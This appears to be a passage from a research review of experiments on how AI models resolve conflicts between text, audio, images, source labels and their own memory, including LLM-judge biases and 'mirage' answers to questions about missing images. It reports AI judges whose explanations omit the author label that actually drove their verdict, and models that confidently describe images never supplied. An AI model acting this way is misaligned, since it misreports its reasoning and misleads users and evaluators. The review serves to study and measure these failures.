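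Audio models give similar results. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ALME's conflicts with synthetic speech. They identified the components that Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox need to answer from text, called the text circuit, and those they need to answer from audio, called the audio circuit. Disabling the text circuit raised the share of answers that matched the audio from 33–44% to 67–85% in Qwen2-Audio, depending on the type of conflict, and from 18–37% to 81–95% in Ultravox. So the models had taken in the audio and could use it when the text circuit was disabled.

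Cho and colleagues describe this as the text pathway actively suppressing the audio. Their experiment shows that the audio information survives, but it can't tell whether the text suppresses that information or simply outweighs it. If the model used a weighted sum of the two sources, removing the text's contribution would also let the audio determine the answer, even if the text had never affected how the model processed the sound. For images, Barua and colleagues' results point to a weighted sum, since letting each source's effect depend on the other hardly improved their predictions. The same analysis with audio could help distinguish the two explanations.

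The order of the inputs also affected at least one model. Qwen2-Audio followed the text about 70% of the time when the text came after the audio, and about half the time when the text came first. Ultravox favored the text in either order.

Information about a voice can also be lost before it reaches the language model. According to Xie and Alanwar, the VoxParadox experiments found that audio components pretrained for speech recognition gradually lose pitch, volume and speaker information as their output becomes more like words. Some features do survive. In Qwen2-Audio, Banerjee and colleagues could read the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the activations entering the language model, although the model almost always repeated the gender stated in the text. A repair that strengthens the audio signal can help only with features the signal still contains.

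Cho and colleagues tried such a repair by copying the audio activations from a late layer back into an early one and running the model again from there. This raised the share of answers that matched the audio from 35% to 46% across eight languages. Banerjee and colleagues could not reproduce the gain. In their version, which used a different synthetic voice, the method changed 26 of 300 answers, improving 14 and making 12 worse. They suspect that the method depends heavily on choosing the right layers.

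Weakening the text worked better. Blocking the direct connection from the false claim to the answer had no effect on multiple-choice questions, because the model had already copied the claim into its representation of the question and the options. When the model wrote a free answer, stopping every new word from drawing on the claim in layers 10 to 21 reduced the share of answers that followed the text from 100% to 38%. This improvement did not carry over to multiple-choice questions, the format that standard audio benchmarks use.

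## Conflict experiments: source labels, formatting and memory against content

When a picture and a sentence disagree, a model may follow the sentence just because it is easier to read. That explanation does not apply when both sources are short texts in the same format. A model can still tell them apart by who supposedly wrote them, how they look, or what it learned about the subject in training.

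### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how much a source's name matters when two conflicting claims are equally plausible. They gave 13 open-weight models two small tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a nationality. The researchers also invented the sources, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about real ones. Each model chose between the two answers and saw every conflict in both orders.

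They measured how far the names moved the model:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named}),$$

where $A$ is one table's answer. If a model gives $A$ a probability of 0.50 without names, and 0.60 when a government agency supports $A$ and a social media user supports the other answer, the names are worth 10 points.

Every model preferred a fact with a source to the same kind of fact marked "No source available". The models also ranked sources similarly, generally putting government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users behind them. They preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect. Having any source could matter much more than which source it was. In Gemma-3-4B, a government agency had a 29.6-point advantage over no source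 but only a 3.4-point advantage over a social media user.

The prompts gave no way to tell which claim was right, so "Can't be answered" would have been a reasonable reply. When the researchers added that option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10% on conflicts without named sources. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behavior and was significantly stronger, but in 38 it was significantly in the opposite direction. So asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to measure how much it relies on them.

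### The same claim twice

The preference for government sources was easy to overturn. The researchers paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Which claim the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
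| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that named two users | 6.2 points | Government |

A second witness had little effect unless the table appeared twice, and a second copy from the same witness had nearly the full effect. An ideal observer would do the opposite. Suppose government agencies are right 95% of the time and social media users 70%, their errors are independent, and only two answers are possible. Against one user, the odds in favor of the agency are

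$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.70/0.30} \approx 8.1.$$

A second copy from the first user leaves the odds at 8.1, but a second independent user lowers them to 3.5. It takes four independent users to reverse them.

Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases not enough. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between governments and social media, although neither source type appeared in the training. They did not test whether this approach works when a claim is repeated in different words, as often happens in real document collections.

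### Told to ignore a source

A model can rank sources sensibly and still use one it should discard. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) built *The SMeL Test*, a media literacy benchmark, around this problem. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to the message board 4chan and a fan fiction site. They gave each document a web address that matched its source and placed it among irrelevant pages. In the prompt, they instructed the tested model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

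In one task, only the dubious document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say it did not know. In another, a reliable document gave a slightly different answer. In the last, the model had to write a factual summary without using the dubious document. These are the error rates when the dubious source was 4chan and the reliable one, if any, was Britannica.

| Model | 4chan alone | 4chan contradicts Britannica | Summary from both |
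|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 18% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 3% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 1% | 24% |
| o3 | 99% | 1% | 41% |

When documents labeled Britannica and 4chan disagreed, OpenAI's o3 almost always preferred Britannica, but it almost always repeated 4chan when it had no other source. The label, or something that went with it, determined which document o3 preferred, but did not stop o3 from using a bad document when there was no competing one. An overseer who tested o3 only on contradictory documents would wrongly conclude that it had learned to reject 4chan.

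The models could often identify the problem with a source. In one summary task, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and should be used with caution, but its final summary named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story.

The documents differed in style as well as in web address, so the test cannot show which one the models relied on. Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired 413 Reuters articles with articles on the same events from unreliable sites, and inserted contradictory details such as the color of someone's shirt. With both articles written as news, error rates rose from 20% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that the difference in style had been helping the models, though many of Gemini's errors were replies of "I don't know", which is fairly defensible when two articles disagree on such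 a detail. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the ones that reason before answering did better on contradictions, so newer models may well do better.

### When a label replaces a check

In Schuster and colleagues' conflict experiments, the model had only the source's name as evidence for which claim was right. Using the name was sensible if governments really are more reliable than strangers on the point in question. A label becomes a shortcut when the model could have checked the claim but follows the label instead.

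*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested the effect of endorsements on scientific, legal and medical questions that have fixed answers. The endorsers had four levels of expertise, and models were still biased towards answers endorsed by those with more. Steering the models' internal activations away from this bias improved their performance, so on these questions the endorsements were interfering with answers the models could partly work out themselves.

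Citations are a more common kind of label. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, invented citations or none. Both kinds of citation raised the rate of hallucination, and invented citations attached to true claims raised it most, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The journal's prestige made little difference. The increase on true claims suggests that citations don't simply make claims more convincing, since that should have reduced errors on those claims. The models may instead have built on the invented reference, or doubted a true claim because its reference looked wrong.

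An opinion may contain no factual claim to check. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' agreement with political statements changed depending on the supposed author's nationality. An author's nationality can help a reader guess the motive behind a statement, but it isn't a reason to agree more or less with the same words.

### Judges that prefer bullet points

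Developers often use one language model to judge other models' answers. The judge sees the whole answer, so the layout should add little information, and a claim about who wrote it should add even less.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and bullet lists. A fair judge would call these pairs ties. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for the plain one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Other pairs contained an answer and a padded version almost three times as long.

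| Judge | Bias towards Markdown | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be justified. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. In this small sample, they chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The size of the bias also depends on the test items. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) notes that a judge's measured preference for an answer with a bullet point varies with the answer's length.

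Studies disagree on whether judges favor longer answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models available in April 2026, and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, with a highest value of about 0.01. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest bias towards length in Soumik's test, had correlations of 0.003 and 0.001. But Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length. A judge could favor padding when two answers are equally good and still show no correlation overall, for instance if the longer answers in the set were often worse. Soumik's pairs come closer to isolating length, but there were only 50.

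Some recent AI judges also ignored style when it shouldn't have affected their scores. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six AI peer reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored scientific papers rewritten to sound like native or non-native English writers. The overall ratings showed no preference for either style. Four reviewers gave the native-sounding versions somewhat better marks for clarity, the one criterion that should depend on the writing.

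### Who supposedly wrote the answer

Labels describing the author changed some judges' choices much more. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair, they added a sentence about each text, for example that an educated author wrote one and an uneducated author wrote the other. They then swapped the labels and measured how much the judge's choices shifted with them. For the stories, the shifts in percentage points were as follows.

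| Judge | Dated 2025, not 1950 | By a human, not an AI | By an educated author | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity shifted verdicts by at most eight points, in no consistent direction. The judges had to give a reason for each verdict, and the last column shows how rarely the reason mentioned the label. Qwen3-235B was able to name the label, since it mentioned education in 76% of its explanations on factual questions. With stories it mostly gave other reasons, although the label moved its choice by 74 points. Most of these judges are old models, so the test is worth repeating with current ones.

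An expert's name or a recent date might be useful evidence about a factual answer that an AI judge cannot verify, but relying on either is hard to defend for a story, which the judge can read in full. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added notes about matters such as popular opinion or authority to answers without changing the answers' own text. AI judges' scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points depending on the note, while human raters found the answers equivalent with and without it.

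Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models internally identify who is speaking more by a text's style than by the tag that marks the speaker's role, even though that tag is part of the model's own input format.

### A document against memory

A model's memory is also a source, and it can contradict a document in the prompt. Earlier experiments on such conflicts produced seemingly conflicting results. In a 2021 experiment, models kept their memorized answer about 47% of the time, while in a 2024 experiment, they adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that researchers had been comparing different situations, each with its own main predictor of which source the model follows.

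When a model sees only a question and one document, the document's quality is supposed to be the main predictor of whether the model relies on the document or its memory. The 2021 experiment replaced a name in an existing passage, so the other details still fitted the old answer, whereas the 2024 experiment used fluent passages written for the purpose. When the model has already stated its own answer, the main predictor is how well it has learned the fact. When the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction matters most.

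Jeripity Venkata tested this with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page served as an estimate of how well a model was likely to know the answer. The models then read a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. The table shows how often they adopted it. Where there are two figures, they are for the least and most viewed thirds of the subjects.

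| Model | Document alone: obscure, famous | Model answers first: obscure, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99%, 99% | 95%, 71% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100%, 99% | 95%, 72% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97%, 97% | 96%, 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95%, 72% | 85%, 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97%, 94% | 64%, 43% | 71% |

All five models followed the document every time when told to use only the document, so this instruction made the largest difference, at 29 to 94 points. Fame mattered for most models once they had committed to an answer. It hardly mattered for Gemini, although Gemini could disregard the document when told to.

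The experiment gives less support to the claim about document quality, because every document was the same kind of plain assertion. That claim relies on the comparison of earlier studies. The models also answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so they often had no correct answer in memory that could conflict with the document. If a model has no stored answer for a film's director, it is reasonable for it to use the name in the document. Some false answers were also absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Llama may have rejected such answers more because they were absurd than because its memory was strong.

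Letting the model answer first draws on its memory, but it also puts the memorized answer into the prompt as a second source. When the prompt only described what GPT-5.5 had "said" earlier, the model followed the document 98% of the time, compared with 84% when its answer appeared in the conversation as its own turn. The difference could come from memory, from a tendency to stay consistent with earlier turns, or from both.

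### London, capital of Poland

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested these predictors on 31 open models with a simpler conflict. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland.

Coherence was the most consistent predictor of whether a model adopted the false claim. All 31 models were more likely to adopt it when the bare statement was replaced with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated it. The median increase was 19 points, with a range of 1 to 57. Such a passage may also repeat the claim, though, and repetition alone has a large effect. Pythia models adopted a false capital 85–97% of the time when it was stated twice.

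Memory strength was a less reliable predictor. Models tended to keep the right capital more often for countries that people write about more, but the pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on enough text may learn even rare facts so well that frequency no longer matters. Their frequency figures came from general text rather than from each model's training data, which might also hide the effect.

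Wording had the largest effect. With the usual question, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital. When the prompt instead continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it gave the memorized capital 95% of the time. Instructions also had a strong effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but here the model had no instruction about which source to use. A researcher who tested only one of these wordings would have concluded either that the model never relies on memory or that it almost always does.

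Placing an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of following the statement from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in a Ministral model. Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without chat formatting and gave the models no room to reason, so the exact figures may not apply to chatbots.

### Documents that people actually find

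*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes a comparison between artificial passages and DRUID, a collection of real documents for checking claims. Direct conflicts with a model's memory, such as a statement that London is the capital of Poland, were rare in the real documents. The artificial passages also exaggerated how often a document pushed a model away from the answer the document supported.

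No single property predicted whether a model would use a real document. Models relied more on pages from fact-checking sites and pages that closely resembled the question, and less on long documents. References to outside sources, which a careful reader might value, had little relation to whether models used a document. Augenstein suspects that models rely more on fact-checking pages because those pages are assertive and direct. But according to Jeripity Venkata's summary of this line of work, assertive wording increases a document's influence in controlled tests but is almost uncorrelated with influence in real documents.

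Studies also differ on what predicts whether a model will stick to its memory when a document contradicts it. Augenstein's group compared facts that never change with facts that change over time or are in dispute. Documents persuaded models more easily about the unchanging facts, and changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. This is a problem for search assistants, which need documents most for facts that change. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity predicted resistance but that the number of edits to a subject's database entry, as a measure of changeability, did not. The two results may not conflict, because the edits covered the whole entry rather than just the fact in question, and the credits of an old film seldom change.

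### Memory as a starting preference

In the weighted-sum rule that Barua and colleagues fitted to images and text, memory has a natural place. It is part of the prior preference $\pi_0$, the model's leaning when it has only the question. For a document with evidence strength $e_D$ and weight $\beta_D$, the rule becomes

$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_D e_D,$$

where a positive score favors the document's answer. A fluent passage would increase $e_D$, and a well-known fact would make $\pi_0$ more negative.

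This one rule could produce all three of Jeripity Venkata's regimes. Suppose a document supplies evidence of 8 at full weight, and the prior is −1 for an obscure fact and −4 for a famous one. The scores are 7 and 4, so the model follows the document both times and fame seems not to matter. If the model's own earlier answer adds −5, the scores become 2 and −1, and the model keeps its memory of the famous fact only. An instruction to use its own knowledge might cut the document's weight to 0.1, making the scores −0.2 and −3.2. The model then keeps its memory of both facts, but only narrowly for the obscure one. Claude showed this pattern under that instruction, still following the document for 12% of obscure facts and none of the famous ones.

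The SMeL results would also fit. If a model cuts the weight of a 4chan post to a quarter, the post still contributes 2, which is enough to determine the answer when nothing opposes it. An encyclopedia entry that contributes −8 easily outweighs it. On this reading, a source label changes the weight of one document, whereas integration bias is a weight for a whole channel.

Nobody has fitted the rule to these experiments. Barua and colleagues say that conflicts with memory remain to be tested, and one of their four models, Qwen3.5-4B, already gave its prior only 53–66% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. The effect of the paragraph about plant cells is harder to explain with the rule. The paragraph isn't evidence for either capital, so it would have to change the weights or the prior, and it did so in opposite directions in different models. Wording could likewise change the strength of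 the prior or the weight given to the statement. Researchers could separate these effects by measuring the prior and the evidence again under each wording.

*The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) warns that a model in these experiments may give the text's answer because it prefers that answer wherever it appears. To check for this with an image and a text, researchers can swap the two claims and see whether the model's answer changes. They cannot easily do this with memory, because they would have to move a fact from the prompt into the model's weights. Instead they compare facts the model probably knows well with facts it probably does not, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how absurd the false answer looks.

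## Removal experiments: what models do without the image or the cue

Researchers cannot easily remove a fact from a model's memory, but they can withhold the picture from a question about a picture. By 2016 they were doing this with early systems for visual question answering. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) examines a dataset of questions that people wrote while looking at photographs. People rarely ask about things that aren't there, so "yes" was right for 87% of the questions that began "Do you see a". "Tennis" was right for 41% of those that began "What sport is". A network that received only the question scored 48%, and the best network that also received the photograph scored 60%. A survey from the same year, *Visual Question Answering*, reports that a simple model scored 30% with only the photograph and 50% with only the question. For most of the questions,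 Goyal and colleagues made guessing harder by adding a similar photograph with a different answer. On these pairs the question-only network fell to 41% and the best network to 54%.

### Images that were never there

Unlike those early networks, which had to give an answer, a current chatbot can reply that the picture is missing, but often it doesn't. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models 200 questions about images, from chest X-rays to license plates, with no image attached. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions without expressing any doubt or mentioning that an image was missing. The researchers call such answers mirages. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate. GPT-5 identified a nonexistent microscope slide as kidney tissue, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it heart muscle.

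Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, falsely telling it that an image was attached. The model reported diseases more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. The false statement makes this a harsh test, but a hospital's software could produce the same input if an upload failed.

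Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) report similar rates in *Detect Before You Leap*. The 14 models they tested produced mirages in 57–75% of cases on a collection that included blank and unrelated images.

### Keeping most of the score

Many answers without an image are correct. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro six benchmarks, with and without the images. MMMU-Pro has college-level questions from 30 subjects, and its makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve. Video-MMMU and Video-MME ask about videos. VQA-RAD has yes-or-no questions about radiology images, MedXpertQA-MM has expert-level medical questions, and MicroVQA has questions about microscope images. The researchers define a mirage score:

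$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

Part of any mirage score comes from luck. On a yes-or-no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, random guessing gets about half the questions right, so a model that scores 80% with images would have a mirage score of about 62.5% even if the text gave no clues to the answers. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, for a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from random guessing from both figures lowers that to 52%, which is still high for a test of medical image reading.

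With training, even a small text model can do well on an image benchmark. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, which cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On ReXVQA's held-out questions, it outscored all the leading multimodal models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because it was trained on questions from the same source, this result doesn't show that it could diagnose patients without their X-rays. But the wording and answer options in ReXVQA evidently contain enough clues for a trained model to outscore radiologists who looked at the X-rays.

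Models may also have seen some test questions during training. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it had learned something about these tests.

### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need the image, test builders often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with that instruction than without it on all three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tried. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with the instruction in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

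The researchers infer that the model works in two different ways, and that answering as if an image were present lets it exploit patterns that it doesn't use when it is told to guess. But they compared the two conditions for only one model, and the guessing instruction also asked it to write down its reasons, so a simpler effect of the prompt could be responsible. Whatever the cause, if the guessing instruction lowers accuracy, a test builder who uses it to filter out questions that models can answer without the image will miss some of them.

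Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter called B-Clean. The models being compared first answer the whole benchmark without images and without any hint that images are missing. The researchers then drop every question that any model got right and compare the models on the rest with images. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA.

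| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
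| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that models can work out three-quarters of these questions from the text. If three models guess at random among five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49.$$

So B-Clean would remove about half the questions in a five-option benchmark even if the text contained no clues. With four options, as in MMMU-Pro, it would remove 58%.

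The questions that survive the filter are also unusual because the text led all three models to a wrong answer. A model that ignored images and always repeated its text-based answer would score zero on them. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is worse than random guessing. Asadi and colleagues say that cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. They note that the rankings changed on two benchmarks, but the models that swapped places were within about two points of each other on roughly 430 and 510 questions, so the changes could easily be due to chance.

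The counts in the table also don't fit Asadi and colleagues' claim that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. For Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, the images added slightly more accuracy than the model had without them. These counts come from the cleaning runs, which may have differed from the runs behind the published averages. Still, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy on these benchmarks when the images were removed, while the other two models kept about two-thirds or more.

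### Questions from medical journals

An earlier set of stress tests, reported in *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), found large differences between benchmarks. The tests used diagnostic questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images and a list of possible answers.

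| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM text only | JAMA with images | JAMA text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

Most of the models answered the JAMA questions almost as well without the images. A detailed case description can be enough for a diagnosis, so this isn't necessarily a fault. Lotfinia and colleagues cite related work on clinical image challenges, in which multimodal models became more accurate as the case included more informative text.

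Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Some ask for little more than the diagnosis. Guessing among the five options should give 20%, but GPT-5 scored 38% without the images and 66% with them.

To find out where the extra points came from, the researchers changed the answer options. Shuffling them reduced GPT-5's text-only score to 32%, and replacing all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions reduced it to 20%. Unrelated answers should be easier to eliminate, and when GPT-5 had the images, the replacement did raise its score, from 66% to 91%. Without the images, GPT-5 seems to have relied on the original set of options. It may have learned which answer goes with that set, perhaps from copies of the questions online.

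Without the images, GPT-4o scored only 3% on the 175 questions because it usually refused to answer. Refusals may also explain part of its 30-point drop on the full NEJM set. A large drop can therefore mean that a model depends heavily on the image or that it refuses to guess.

### What the score leaves open

A model that scores well without images can answer the questions without them, but it may still use an image when it has one. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with images and 60 right without. At least 20 of its 80 right answers depended on the images. It may have answered the other 60 from the text alone, or it may have read the images and found the same answers that the text suggested, so the images could have contributed to all 80.

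Under the additive rule for text and image, a model could give the image full weight and still keep its answer without it, as long as the text contained enough evidence. To measure how much the image contributes when it is present, an experimenter has to keep an image in place and change what it shows.

Lotfinia and colleagues did both with chest X-rays. The last column of the table shows the share of correct answers that changed when they swapped in an X-ray with the opposite label, minus the share that changed when they swapped in one with the same label.

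| Model | Correct answers kept without the X-ray | Changes due to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86% | 1 point |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64% | 23 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | None (declined to answer) | 31 points |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 65% (noise in place of the X-ray) | 42 points |

The last row shows that the removal figures can be misleading. The RAD-DINO classifier reads only the X-ray, so it cannot answer from the wording of a question. It still kept 65% of its correct answers when noise replaced the X-ray, because it answered yes to most of the noise images and yes was often correct. Yet it was the most sensitive to the finding of all the systems in the table. Qwen3-VL-32B kept almost the same share of its correct answers, and it also used the image.

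Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers when the X-ray was swapped, but about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. A test without the swaps that kept the finding the same would have suggested that the model used the image a little. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question.

Even a model that passes the swap test may be relying on the wrong part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this on 452 X-rays in which radiologists had marked the finding. Blacking out the marked area changed 30% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers, while blacking out an area of the same size at a matched position elsewhere changed 10%. For Qwen3-VL-32B the figures were 18% and 14%, so its answers depended only slightly more on the marked area than on a comparable one. In some X-rays a second marked area stayed visible, which may have reduced the effect of blacking out the first.

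### Images that change the answer

Gu and colleagues also took 40 NEJM questions whose answers depended on specific visual features and replaced each image with one that fit a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 81% to 48%. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely on brittle associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read.

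The same numbers show that GPT-5 used the images. It answered 83% of the questions correctly with the original images, and those answers became wrong when the images were swapped. If it had ignored the swap and kept its old answers, it could have scored at most 17%. It scored 52%, so it must have switched to the new image's answer on at least 35% of the questions. The researchers chose these questions because the image was important, so the result does not measure how often GPT-5 uses images in general.

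Tests with pictures that contradict common expectations lead to a similar conclusion. In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models about images with features such as unusual colors or numbers of objects. One answer described the image and another described what people would normally expect. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Flash chose the answer that matched the image 92% of the time, GPT-5.1 77% and Claude Haiku 4.5 66%. When the prompt also falsely stated that the scene was normal, the figures were 95%, 77% and 55%.

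GPT-5.1 therefore usually follows the image when an ordinary scene contradicts its expectations, although it keeps about two-thirds of its accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM without images. Neither result predicts what it would do with an X-ray and a clinical note that contradicts it. In the experiment by Restrepo and colleagues, its predecessor GPT-5 nearly always followed the note.

Some researchers compare a model's full responses with and without the image, rather than only its scores. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) removed the image and labeled the model's original response a mirage if the new one was nearly the same, or genuine if it responded that an image was needed. They trained simple probes on the activations of two open models with the image present. Probes on the residual stream, the running state that each layer updates, distinguished single responses of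 the two kinds with 57–75% accuracy. Probes on the attention components often did better, reaching 86% in one case. Probes given matched pairs of responses reached up to 97%.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize two types of mirage, one in which the model answers from the wording of the question and another in which it internally constructs a false image. Their labels share the removal test's weakness, because a model that looked carefully at an image and found what it would have guessed anyway would count as having a mirage. The probes may partly detect how readily a question invites an answer.

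Developers can train models to decline when the image is missing, but testing them with blank images may wrongly suggest that the problem is solved. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that reduced mirages on invalid images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models. Mirages on blank images disappeared. Those that remained occurred mostly with wrong images from the right domain, and the models also began to decline some valid images.

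### A cat with elephant skin

Removal and conflict experiments have led to opposite answers to the well-known question of whether image classifiers recognize objects by shape or by surface texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software that repaints one image in the style of another to make conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed these to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier, that had been trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection. One CNN, ResNet-50, gave the cat a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan. In general, the networks followed the texture and people followed the shape. ResNet-50 learned to use shape after training on repainted images, so its design did not force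 it to rely on texture.

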